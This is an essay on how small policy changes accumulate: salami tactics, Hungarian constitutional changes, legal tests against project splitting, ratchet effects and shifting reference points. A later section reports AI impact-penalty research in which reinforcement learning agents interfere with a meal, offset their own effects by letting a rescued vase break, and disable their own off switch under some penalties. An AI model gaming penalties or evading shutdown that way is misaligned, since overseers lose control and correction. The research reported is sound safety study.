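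Gieczewski (2023) finds in a preliminary draft, *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, that small random shocks can reverse this result. Suppose a worker's tolerance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, and that in each period a good or bad day, which the employer cannot observe, shifts it by up to 10 either way. Every worker accepts a demand of 90. At 92, a worker leaves only if her tolerance is below 102 and she has nearly the worst possible day. The probability that she leaves is one in a thousand at 92 and one in four thousand at 91. Halving the increase above 90 halves the gain but cuts the risk to a quarter, so some small increase is always worth the risk.

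If a worker stays after a small increase in demands, the employer can be slightly more confident that her tolerance is not at the bottom of the range, so the next small increase also looks safe. In Gieczewski's model with workers who don't look ahead, demands rise until practically all of them have left. Long periods of slow increases can alternate with sudden large increases.

A worker who looks ahead can sometimes prevent this. If she takes any unexpected increase as a sign that much larger ones are coming, she may leave at once, and the employer holds back for fear of losing her. That restraint disappears if she cannot clearly tell whether the employer has asked for more than she expected.

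In Fearon's model the loser becomes too weak to resist, while in Gieczewski's the worker stays as strong as ever and finally walks out. Neither ending applies directly to policy, because opponents can usually object without leaving for good. But a sponsor who receives no objections to a first extension learns something about how many a second will attract. An opponent who stays silent to avoid the trouble of objecting also appears not to mind.

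### Conditions that favour slicing

*Salami Tactics*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, defines the practice in international politics by four features: the rivalry is lasting, one side changes the situation without the other's consent (a fait accompli), each change is limited enough to avoid major retaliation, and more may follow. The article cites Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as through threats.

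The article uses a formal model to derive five conditions that make the tactic attractive. Its historical example is the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent to encourage a revolt in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison announced the annexation of the surrounding district. In 1812 a band of 70 Georgians and nine Floridians occupied Amelia Island, further east. Madison disavowed them in public but told Georgia's governor not to make them give the island back. American forces took Mobile in 1813.

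In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except St. Augustine. President James Monroe blamed Jackson for going too far, while Monroe's secretary of state used the conquests to press Spain for a treaty. Spain ceded Florida in 1819, and the United States agreed to pay up to five million dollars of private claims against Spain.

| Condition | Florida | Possible counterpart in an approval process |
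|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would be costly | A war could have finished off Spain's failing empire | Opponents need a lawsuit or a long campaign |
| Reversal is unlikely | Spain had lost control of most of the territory | Staff and equipment come to depend on the change |
| Each step is cheap | Agents, rebels and militias did much of the work | Filing a proposal costs little |
| The rival's fear of further steps can be reduced | Presidents blamed private actors and pleaded self-defence | The sponsor calls the change technical or temporary |
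| Further gains are possible | American ambitions reached well beyond Florida | The sponsor can ask again next quarter |

The case was chosen because it fits the concept closely, so it illustrates the five conditions without testing them. Spanish leaders were not fooled by American conduct, which they considered "Machiavellian". They signed because they could neither win a war nor restore their authority. Spain's weakness, rather than the small size of the steps, might explain most of the outcome.

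An approval process removes one of the four features, because a sponsor must ask before acting. Some sponsors avoid this by starting a "pilot" first and seeking approval once people rely on it.

### Hungary after 2010

A later case is Hungary, where small procedural changes prepared the way for large ones. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won about 53 percent of the party-list vote and just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes.

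Some of the later changes were large and made in a single step. In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution about five weeks after receiving the bill, without the support of any opposition party. Later that year it replaced the electoral system. A limit on the size of each change would have stopped both.

The changes of 2010 fit better. The new majority used a two-thirds vote to repeal a 1990s rule that had required four-fifths of members to agree on how to draft a new constitution. It also changed how constitutional judges were nominated, so that the majority no longer needed other parties' consent, and barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget. Each change could pass for a matter of procedure, but together they weakened the bodies best placed to resist the larger steps, much as losing a riverbank weakens the side that gives it up in Fearon's model.

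In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele described how such rules combine. A government can defend almost any single rule by pointing to a respected democracy that has it. Reviewers who work through a checklist will then pass every rule, although the combination may entrench the ruling party. She called such a state a Frankenstate, after Frankenstein's monster, which was stitched together from ordinary parts.

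The electoral law illustrates her point. It replaced two rounds of voting in each district with one, as in Britain, which hurts a divided opposition. It raised the share of members elected in districts from 46 to 53 percent. It also gave parties extra list votes based on their candidates' winning margins. In 2014 Fidesz took about 45 percent of the list vote and again won two-thirds of the seats, so it could still amend the constitution alone. The new law wasn't the only cause, since the old system had also given the largest party a much larger share of the seats than of the vote.

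In Scheppele's account, the harm comes from interactions between rules, so reviewers would miss it even if they measured each rule perfectly in isolation. To control drift, a reviewer has to assess the whole set of rules that would be in force after the change.

### Counting related proposals as one

The most direct remedy for deliberate splitting is to treat related proposals as one. The opponent in the numerical example would then face a single change with a harm of 20 and would readily oppose it, since the burden of opposing it is only 5. But deciding which proposals are related is difficult.

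European Union law uses a test of combined effect. A directive requires an environmental assessment before authorities approve a project likely to have significant effects, and lets member states set thresholds for many kinds of project. Ireland had set thresholds by size alone. Many peat extraction sites fell below the limit, and none had been assessed, although together they were destroying valuable bogs. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999) the Court of Justice held that developers must not be able to avoid the directive by splitting projects, and that projects likely to have significant effects when taken together must not all escape assessment.

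This test does not require proof that anyone planned the series. In a 2009 case, the Court applied similar reasoning to a power line split by the border between Austria and Italy. The Austrian section was about seven kilometres long, under the 15-kilometre threshold, but the Court held that Austria had to count the whole line, which was far above it. A developer can still try to get round the test by building one part and presenting the next, years later, as a minor extension. National authorities also have to judge which combined effects are significant, and they may want the project to go ahead.

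Regulations under the US National Environmental Policy Act long contained two relevant rules. The first required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever took them. The second required agencies to assess connected actions together, such as those that could not proceed without each other or were justified only as part of a larger scheme. Courts often asked whether a project had "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building alone. A road builder could satisfy this test by ending each section at a town, so that every section was useful by itself.

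Both rules lost much of their force in 2025. The White House office responsible for the regulations withdrew them from April, leaving agencies to rely on their own procedures. In May the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. It held that the agency reviewing the railway did not have to assess the additional drilling and refining the railway might cause, because those were separate projects. It also told courts to give agencies wide discretion over how far their reviews should extend. Agencies can often still consider cumulative effects, but opponents of a project will find it harder to force them to.

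American tax law has the step-transaction doctrine, under which a court can treat formally separate steps as one transaction. Courts use three tests:

- **Binding commitment:** was the taxpayer already bound to take the later step when taking the first?
- **End result:** did the parties intend from the outset to reach the final position?
- **Interdependence:** would the earlier step have been pointless without the later one?

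The binding-commitment test is the easiest to apply, but also the easiest to evade, because the parties can leave the last contract unsigned. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), the taxpayers were shareholders who wanted the Supreme Court to treat a telephone company's two distributions of a subsidiary's shares as one. The company had distributed about 57 percent of the shares in 1961 and the rest in 1963. The Court refused to combine them because the company had made no binding commitment in 1961 to the later distribution. The other two tests cover more transactions, but they depend on evidence about purposes, which taxpayers can weaken by waiting between steps and recording a separate business reason for each.

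A decision market could use a simpler test that treats all changes to the same rule within a stated period as one proposal. Traders would compare the proposed retention period with the one in force when the series of changes began, and the margin and the cap would apply to the whole difference. This would catch repeated extensions of the retention period, but not a proposal to let more agencies search the data, which changes a different rule and may do more harm to privacy. A test of combined effect would catch that too, but somebody would have to estimate the effect on privacy, which the welfare measure leaves out.

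Under a broad test, a sponsor with a harmless proposal may have to answer for everything that others have changed before, and may give up. A narrow test that applies only when there is a plan or a commitment avoids this problem, but it would miss forty extensions proposed by forty unconnected sponsors.

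## Ratchets and shifting reference points: why small changes accumulate without a plan

Forty unconnected sponsors can lengthen the police retention period as far as one determined ministry can. Later officials often leave the extensions that turned out badly in place, even when nobody is coordinating the changes. Ratchet effects can make a step hard to reverse, and people may stop noticing how far policy has moved because they judge it against a recent version.

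### Government growth after crises

The best-known ratchet argument is about the size of government. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that crises, above all the two world wars and the Great Depression, permanently enlarged government in the United States. He divides each episode into five stages: normal growth, rapid expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal growth again. The retrenchment is incomplete, so government ends up larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its old rate.

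That hypothetical path is the right comparison, because a government that was growing anyway will be larger after a war than before it. Suppose public spending is 10 percent of national income and rises by half a point a year. Without a war, it would reach 13 percent after six years. If spending falls back to 12 percent after a six-year war, there is no ratchet, although spending is higher than before. If it falls only to 16 percent, the war has added three points. To count as a ratchet, that gap must also last, since slower growth later could close it.

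Higgs attributes the expansion to governments hiding costs. In an emergency people want quick action, but their support falls as the visible cost rises. A government that conscripts soldiers and controls prices needs less tax revenue than one that pays market rates, so citizens underestimate what they are giving up.

For the incomplete retreat, many scholars point to agencies and their clients, who defend programmes once they exist. Higgs accepts this but thinks it explains too little, because courts and legislators also changed their views of what government may do. He puts more weight on what people learn. Those who have lived under wartime controls find that some of the predicted disasters did not happen, and officials get better at running the controls. Some people also build careers on them. In an encyclopedia entry, Higgs, in *Government Growth*, gives the example of New York City's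 rent controls, which date from the Second World War. The entry also includes estimates of government spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), among them these:

| Year | United States | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 1920 | 12.1 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| 1937 | 19.7 | 30.0 | 16.5 |
| 1960 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| 1980 | 31.4 | 43.0 | 60.1 |
| 1996 | 32.4 | 43.0 | 64.1 |

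Between 1913 and 1920 the British share doubled while neutral Sweden's hardly moved, which fits the thesis well. But Sweden also stayed out of the Second World War, and by 1980 its share was far higher than the other two countries'. War therefore cannot be the main reason for large government everywhere. Higgs also discusses industrialisation, the spread of voting rights and changing ideas.

Economists have tested a related idea, the displacement effect. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, observed that British public spending per head peaked in each world war, then settled at a higher level than before the war. They argue that governments normally want to spend more than taxpayers will tolerate. A war raises the taxes people will tolerate, and when it ends the government can spend the revenue on things it already wanted to do.

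The results of these tests are mixed. Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, found four structural breaks in the ratio of spending to GDP in British data going back to 1836, two of which coincided with major social upheavals. Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, report that Diamond (1977) found no support for the effect, while Goff (1998) found some in American data for 1889 to 1995, particularly after 1930.

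Durevall and Henrekson used data for Sweden and Britain from the early nineteenth century onward to test a version of the ratchet that works through ordinary recessions. If each recession raises the spending share by one point and the next boom lowers it by only 0.6, every cycle adds 0.4 points. They found some sign of this asymmetry between the world wars, but it seems to have been short-lived. The evidence was stronger for Britain from 1948 to 2006, but there the asymmetry came from fast spending growth in good times, not from recessions. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of the growth in spending. The share can also fall substantially, as Sweden's did from 60 percent in 1980 to 54.3 percent in 2006. They link the decline in both countries partly to a smaller proportion of children and old people.

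Higgs could reply that spending is the wrong measure, because he cares mainly about how many economic decisions the government controls. A drafted army and a volunteer army may have the same number of soldiers, but only the draft takes away their choice of whether to serve. The distinction is fair, but it makes the thesis much harder to test, because there is no agreed measure of that kind of authority. The thesis still attracts interest, and *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a symposium on it.

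The evidence is better for American federal taxes and transfers (payments such as pensions and veterans' benefits) around the Second World War, which Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016) studied in *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.* Federal revenue rose from about 7.2 percent of GDP in 1939 to a peak of 19.6 percent in 1943. After the war it stayed between 14.5 and about 18 percent. Transfers fell from 2 percent in 1940 to under 1 percent in 1943, then settled at around 5 percent or more. Beetsma et al. note, however, that Rockoff (1998) found little evidence of a ratchet in civilian spending around several American wars.

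Their explanation is that the war changed the status quo, which can keep taxes higher even if nobody changes their mind about them. Suppose, in a simplified version with made-up figures, that the chair of a committee wants taxes at 5 percent of national income, the median voter wants 12 percent, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. Only the chair can propose changes, and the voter can reject them. If taxes start at 7 percent, they stay there because the chair won't propose an increase. Then a war pushes them to 15 percent. Both now want a cut, but the voter will reject anything below 9 percent, which is as far from 12 as 15 is. The chair proposes 9 percent, and taxes end up two points higher than before the war.

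The result depends on how far the war moves the status quo. If the war had moved it to 20 percent, the voter would have accepted even the chair's ideal of 5 percent, and taxes would have ended up lower than they began. To judge whether a temporary measure will have lasting effects, an auditor should therefore ask who controls the proposals when it ends and what happens if those proposals fail.

### How an adoption margin protects old policies

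An adoption margin creates a ratchet even if nobody has an interest in keeping the old policy. Let *v* be the amount that a policy adds to measured welfare, compared with not having it. The markets adopt the policy if *v* is at least the margin *m*. Once it is in force, repealing it gains −*v*, so a repeal passes only if *v* has fallen to −*m* or below. Anywhere between those two values, whatever is in force stays in force. With a margin of 0.5:

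| Present value of the policy | Proposal to adopt it | Proposal to repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.4 | Fails | Fails |
| −0.4 | Fails | Fails |
| −0.6 | Fails | Passes |

A policy that entered at 0.6 and has since fallen to −0.4 survives because repeal would gain only 0.4. Ten such policies lower welfare by 4.0 points, but no single repeal passes. Forty policies, each with a value just above the threshold for repeal, would lower welfare by almost 20 points.

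Policies lose value for ordinary reasons, such as criminals learning to leave their phones at home or the problem that justified a rule going away. Selection also makes adopted policies do worse on average than the markets predicted, because overestimated proposals clear the margin more often.

The margin doesn't favour new rules as such. Ten useful reforms worth 0.4 each would also fail, for the same total loss of 4.0, and a repealed policy would have to clear the full margin to return. The direction of drift depends on what people propose. If sponsors mostly propose new rules, each adoption adds another policy that the margin then protects. Repeal may also require extra work, such as retraining staff. If that work lowers the value of repeal by 0.3, a policy's value has to fall to −0.8 before its repeal passes.

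Dropping the margin for repeals would remove some good policies along with the bad ones, because forecasts are noisy. With the forecast errors assumed earlier (a standard deviation of a quarter of a point), a policy whose true value is 0.1 will look harmful about 34 percent of the time. A possible compromise is to set a smaller margin for repeals than for adoptions, though more policies would then be repeatedly adopted and repealed.

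The other option is to combine several repeals in one proposal, as some periodic reviews do. If the effects of the ten policies add up, repealing them together gains 4.0 points, which is eight times the margin, so the proposal passes.

The combined effect of several changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose ten safety checks cost 0.4 each and all catch the same accidents. Removing any one of them saves 0.4 and does no harm, but removing all ten saves 4.0 and lets through accidents that cost, say, 6.0. Adding up separate effects can also understate the savings. Ten reporting duties may share one office, so that dropping one saves almost nothing while dropping all ten closes the office. Traders therefore have to price the bundle as a whole instead of adding up ten separate forecasts. They should also expect sponsors to abuse bundling. A bundle that repeals nine policies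 worth −0.4 each and one worth 1.0 would gain 2.6 and pass, although it would be better to repeal the nine and keep the tenth.

A per-change cap can make a bundled repeal impossible. After ten extensions of 10 percent, the police retention period stands at about 78 days. If each extension now makes the policy 0.4 points worse, going back to 30 days would improve it by 4.0 points but cut the period by 61 percent. A 10 percent cap that also applied to reductions would forbid this. Sponsors could only propose one step back at a time, and each step would improve the policy too little to clear the margin. Together, the cap and the margin would keep a policy in place that neither would keep alone.

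It seems sensible to exempt a return to an earlier version from the cap. The institution has some experience of that version, so it can forecast the effects with less guesswork than for a new policy equally far from the current one. But that experience may be old, and a 30-day limit might work quite differently once investigators have organised their work around 78 days.

### How one decision makes the next more likely

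Earlier steps can also encourage further ones. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision that someone might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that person opposes. The two decisions need not be similar. The risk depends on whether voters, judges and legislators will in fact distinguish between them, not on whether a careful thinker could. Three of his mechanisms apply most directly to small changes.

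**Small change tolerance.** Volokh imagines a proposal to ban .50-caliber rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims the ban would much affect gun rights or crime. Most voters won't spend time on it and will follow the politicians or organisations they usually trust. Reporters also lose interest, because the sixth or seventh step in a sequence is hardly news. Unlike the opponent in salami tactics, these voters barely have a view. Policy then tends to drift in the direction that influential institutions or a committed minority prefer, which could equally be towards fewer restrictions.

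**Attitude-altering slopes.** People who lack the time to study a question may treat a law's existence as evidence that it is justified. Volokh's example is a camera that photographs drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph those who are breaking traffic laws. Others will conclude that it may record anything people do in public, and will be readier to accept cameras throughout the city. Volokh suspects that this happens more often when people have no strong views, trust the legal system and find the subject complicated, but he calls these conjectures unproven. Data retention seems to meet at least the last condition.

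In a **political power slope**, one decision changes the size of the groups that will vote on the next. Suppose half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban loses by 52.5 percent to 47.5. The legislature then requires new buyers to take a costly safety course, and over the years the share of voters who own guns falls to 40 percent. The same ban would now win by 53 to 47, although neither group has changed its views. The majority changes sides once ownership drops below about 45.5 percent. Something similar could happen with location data if the first extensions paid for analysts and contractors who would later lobby for more.

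Volokh acknowledges that if voters were fully informed and each had one settled favourite policy, liking others less the further they were from it, a policy that was unpopular today would stay unpopular whatever passed in the meantime. He thinks this is often a reasonable first approximation. He lists six ways gun registration could lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. In both, registration makes confiscation easier to enforce. Resisting a modest step can also backfire if it angers people into demanding a larger one.

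His examples are mostly hypothetical, and he asks for historical and statistical research to test them. One real case he quotes is from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the regional health commission denied that there was a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places, and said the commission was mainly concerned about minors' access to cigarette machines. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. But attitudes to smoking were changing across the country, so the ban might well have come without the earlier measure.

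Fear of a slippery slope can also make people vote against a change they like because they expect it to lead to one they don't. Volokh suggests that firm constitutional rights can help, because voters who trust that a limit will hold can accept a small burden without worrying about the next one.

### When every step looks worth taking

A series of acceptable steps can end somewhere unacceptable even without politics. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a case with only one person in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has an "off" setting and 1,000 others, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out the settings and compare them. He then either stays where he is or receives $10,000 to move up one setting permanently.

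Each move up looks like a good deal, since he gets $10,000 for a difference he cannot feel. But if he always accepts, he ends up with ten million dollars and in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero. He finds no reason to stop as long as he compares each setting only with the last one. The weekly trials also let him compare it with zero, which would show him the problem.

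Quinn argues that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy rejected the puzzle's premise in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence* (1997), arguing that a setting can be worse than the one before it even if he cannot feel the difference. If each setting can be given a value, and the last setting, with all the money, is worse than the first, then at least one step must have made him worse off.

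That reply is convincing if his preferences fit on a single scale, which defenders of the puzzle may deny. He also still has to find the harmful steps, and he cannot do so by feel. An institution that counts any privacy loss too small to notice as zero makes the same mistake as the man with the dial. Keeping three more days of data may make almost no difference to anyone, but keeping 1,328 more days surely does, so at least some of the small additions must contribute to the loss.

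### Getting used to each new level

Unlike the man with the dial, who can always go back and feel what zero was like, people judging a public policy usually rely on memory. Some evidence suggests that the level they treat as normal changes quite quickly.

Frances Moore and colleagues studied how people's sense of normal weather shifts in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019). They used more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between 2014 and 2016, to measure how much people in each county posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and season. People posted less about it if their county had seen similar temperatures in recent years. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge what is normal roughly by the weather they experienced between two and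 eight years earlier.

When people compare a policy with what it was a fixed number of years earlier, they can miss any amount of steady drift. Suppose a council raises its parking charge by ten cents every year, and residents compare the charge with what it was five years before. They see a 50-cent increase in the fifth year and the same increase in the thirtieth, although by then the charge has risen by three dollars in total.

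Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts and found that extreme temperatures continued to worsen it even after people had stopped remarking on them. Silence didn't mean that people had adapted here, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a policy has become harmless because complaints have died down. However, Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public, and posting about the weather is very different from objecting to a law.

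The way a record is presented can also affect how large a change seems. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, ran experiments with 799 participants. Some saw a gradual measure, such as a town's average winter temperatures, and others saw a yes-or-no measure of the same trend, such as whether the lake froze each winter. Those who saw the yes-or-no record rated the impact of climate change about 0.4 standard deviations higher. This is a moderate effect. If the ratings are roughly normal, a random member of the yes-or-no group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 61 percent of the time.

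An auditor could use this by reporting both the exact retention period and whether it has passed 90 days. But follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no record works by creating an illusion of a sudden shift. Whoever picks the threshold can therefore make slow drift look like a crisis, so they should probably have to pick it before the changes begin.

Politicians can also move reference points on purpose. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato model citizens who value democracy and judge a leader against what they expected. Suppose, for illustration, that citizens rate the state of democracy at 10. The leader attacks a democratic norm, and they now expect it to fall to 6. When he stops at 8, they are relieved, although democracy is two points weaker than before. In the model, this relief can raise support for a leader who weakens democracy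 gradually, and citizens feel it because they dislike backsliding. This works only if they are uncertain enough about what he wants. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Results about perception may not carry over to institutions, because institutions keep written records. A clerk can look up the original 30-day limit, while few people could say what the average temperature was 20 winters ago. Traders in a decision market are paid according to measured welfare, so they have no reason to care whether a policy feels normal. Habituation matters more for representatives and the public. Representatives used to long retention may never think of adding privacy to the welfare measure, and the public may not ask them to.

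Turnover can also cause an institution to lose knowledge of an earlier limit faster than its individual members forget it. An official who arrived when the limit was 78 days never worked under the 30-day limit, and will treat 78 days as the starting point unless her files contain the older figure.

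## Choosing what to compare with: lessons from AI impact penalties

An official who finds the old 30-day limit in the files still has to decide whether to compare today's 78 days with it. If a court would have ordered a longer period anyway, that comparison would lead the official to blame the approval process for a change it did not cause.

In the late 2010s, AI safety researchers studied a similar choice for software agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They wanted to keep these agents from causing side effects. If a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room quickly, the robot has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer could deduct points for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else the robot might damage. An impact penalty is more general because it deducts points for changing the environment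 relative to a baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, d is the deviation of the resulting state from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent whose task is to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it has reason to walk around a vase, because the few seconds it would save by walking into it are worth less than the penalty.

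The paper compares three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent never acted.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent skipped only its latest action.

Suppose a council raises its parking charge by 10 cents in each of three years, and a national law adds 20 cents in the second year. The charge goes from 100 cents to 150. After the third increase, the charge is 50 cents above the starting-state baseline (100), 30 above the inaction baseline (120) and 10 above the stepwise inaction baseline (140).

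### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there equally fast with or without pushing the sushi off the belt, so it has no good reason to touch the sushi.

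In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. It should then leave the vase alone for the rest of the 20-step episode.

The agents trained for 10,000 episodes, with fewer and fewer random moves and none in the last 1,000. The researchers rated their behaviour on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is the undesirable behaviour, and averaged the ratings over 20 runs. These are the results for one common way of measuring deviation, called discounted relative reachability:

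| Gridworld | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | High | 0 | High |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi away from the person. Once someone has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer return to the starting state, so it is penalized even though it did nothing. It can avoid the penalty by preventing the meal. Researchers call this interference.

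With the inaction baseline, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its 50 points, then put the vase back on the belt, and it broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized for every step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is one point per step and 18 steps remain, the agent would lose up to 18 points by keeping the vase safe. It has already collected its reward, so it loses nothing by letting the vase break. Taking an action that cancels earlier effects to reduce the measured deviation is called offsetting.

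The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. The person would have eaten the sushi whether or not the agent took its latest action, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. It receives one penalty for the vase, at the step when it moves it. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase.

In both failures, the agent behaved much worse with the penalty than without it. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best ratings, so none of the eight would have prevented the failure. This selection also makes the successes look a little better than they should, since a real designer has no such ratings to choose β with.

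A few combinations avoided the failures for uninteresting reasons. One measure counted only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. In the sushi gridworld, the belt keeps moving, so the agent can never return to the starting state whatever it does. This penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's behavior. In the vase gridworld, some versions ignored any change that the agent could reverse. Taking the vase off the belt then carried no penalty, so the agent had no reason to offset it.

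Institutions can fail in both ways. If a council judges its officials by whether traffic stays at its 2010 level, they can succeed by discouraging people from moving to the town, which is interference because those people had their own reasons to come. A hospital has a reason to offset if it earns a bonus for each patient it admits from a waiting list but pays for every day its wards are fuller than forecast. It can admit the patients, collect the bonus and send them home too early.

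Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formally define interference in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Their agent earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. To check for interference, they set the current task's reward to zero. If the agent could then earn more by departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing, the extra reward gives it an incentive to interfere.

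In the sushi gridworld, an agent with this extra reward interfered once per episode, because sushi that has been eaten can't be used in any later task. When the researchers counted only tasks that would still have been achievable under the default policy, the agent never interfered. A version that estimated the rewards with a small neural network averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the default policy and 0.05 with it.

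An auditor can apply the same test to a target for limiting drift by asking whether anyone would propose a given change if its only effect were to improve the reported figure.

### What counts as a deviation

A penalty also needs a way to measure distance from the baseline. The 2018 paper starts from reachability. R(x; y) is 1 if x and y are the same state, falls by 1 percent for each step the agent needs to get from x to y, and is 0 if it can never get there. The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which is how hard it is to get from the current state sₜ back to the baseline state s′ₜ.

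The trouble is that unreachability takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over all states:

d = average over all states s of max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Suppose there are four states and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If we ignore the small reductions for distance, an action that cuts off one state has a deviation of 0.25, and one that cuts off three has a deviation of 0.75.

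The researchers tested the difference in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay forever, or take a slightly longer route and push it to a better place. Both actions make the starting state unreachable. Under every baseline, the agent pushed the box into the corner with the unreachability penalty and got near-optimal results with relative reachability.

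A planning rule based only on whether a project does irreversible damage has the same defect. Once a developer has felled one ancient tree, felling the other ninety-nine doesn't change the project's status under the rule.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a broader measure, attainable utility, which tracks how much the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of possible goals has changed. Unlike the relative reachability formula above, it normally counts gains in ability as well as losses. Counting gains changed the result of a test where the agent could disable its own off switch. By default, someone would switch the agent off before it reached its goal. Disabling the switch therefore gave the agent more options than it had under the inaction baseline, and penalties that counted only losses did not penalize this. Agents disabled the switch under those penalties but left it alone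 when the penalty also counted gains.

Similarly, a reviewer who counts only lost options could miss the danger in a proposal to remove the expiry date from an approval process. Counting gains has a drawback too, because it also discourages changes that create useful new options.

None of these measures distinguishes good changes from bad ones unless somebody builds that in. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant run by an AI system. If the penalty depends on the total mass of waste, the system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of something harmless, such as oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the system will shut the plant down before it switches to the harmless reaction. Counting days of data retention has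 a similar weakness, because three more days of records count the same whether they come from car parks or political demonstrations.

### What the stepwise baseline forgets

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, it is still intact one step later, so the drop seems harmless. By the time the vase hits the ground, skipping the latest action would no longer save it.

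Researchers deal with this by comparing two forecasts, called inaction rollouts. One starts from the current state, and the other starts from the state that would exist if the agent had skipped its latest action. In both, the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the first forecast but not in the second, so the agent is penalized when it drops the vase. Turner and colleagues compared the forecasts at a single later moment, which misses any effects after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, with less weight on more distant steps.

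Traders in a decision market also compare two forecasts, but they can take later decisions into account. Lindner and colleagues point out that an inaction rollout assumes a robot that jumps will make no attempt to land. If traders assumed no further approvals after a first extension, their forecast would similarly miss what that extension makes possible.

Even with rollouts, an agent incurs a penalty for each delayed effect only once, and then has no reason to prevent it. The 2020 paper illustrates this with an agent that must open a door to leave a house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast includes the wind. A moment later, the baseline includes both the open door and the vase breaking. The earlier penalty stands whether or not the vase breaks, so the agent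 leaves the door open.

Cumulative drift happens for the same reason. Rejecting a proposal leaves the status quo in place, just as skipping the latest action leaves the world as it was a moment before. An approval process that compares each proposal with the status quo therefore uses the stepwise baseline, as does a drug regulator that compares each new treatment only with the previous one. Each approved change becomes part of the status quo with which the next proposal is compared. At 78 days, the police retention period is 7 days longer than it was before the last extension, but 48 days longer than it was originally.

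### How the shape of a penalty affects splitting

A per-change cap doesn't account for earlier changes. Penalties add up over a series, but they don't always discourage a long one, because the total depends on how the penalty grows with the size of each step.

Suppose a sponsor wants to move a policy by 10 units, and the penalty for each step is the square of its distance from the current status quo. The penalty for one step of 10 is 100. For ten steps of 1, it is 1 each, or 10 in total, and for a hundred steps of 0.1, it is 0.01 each, or 1 in total.

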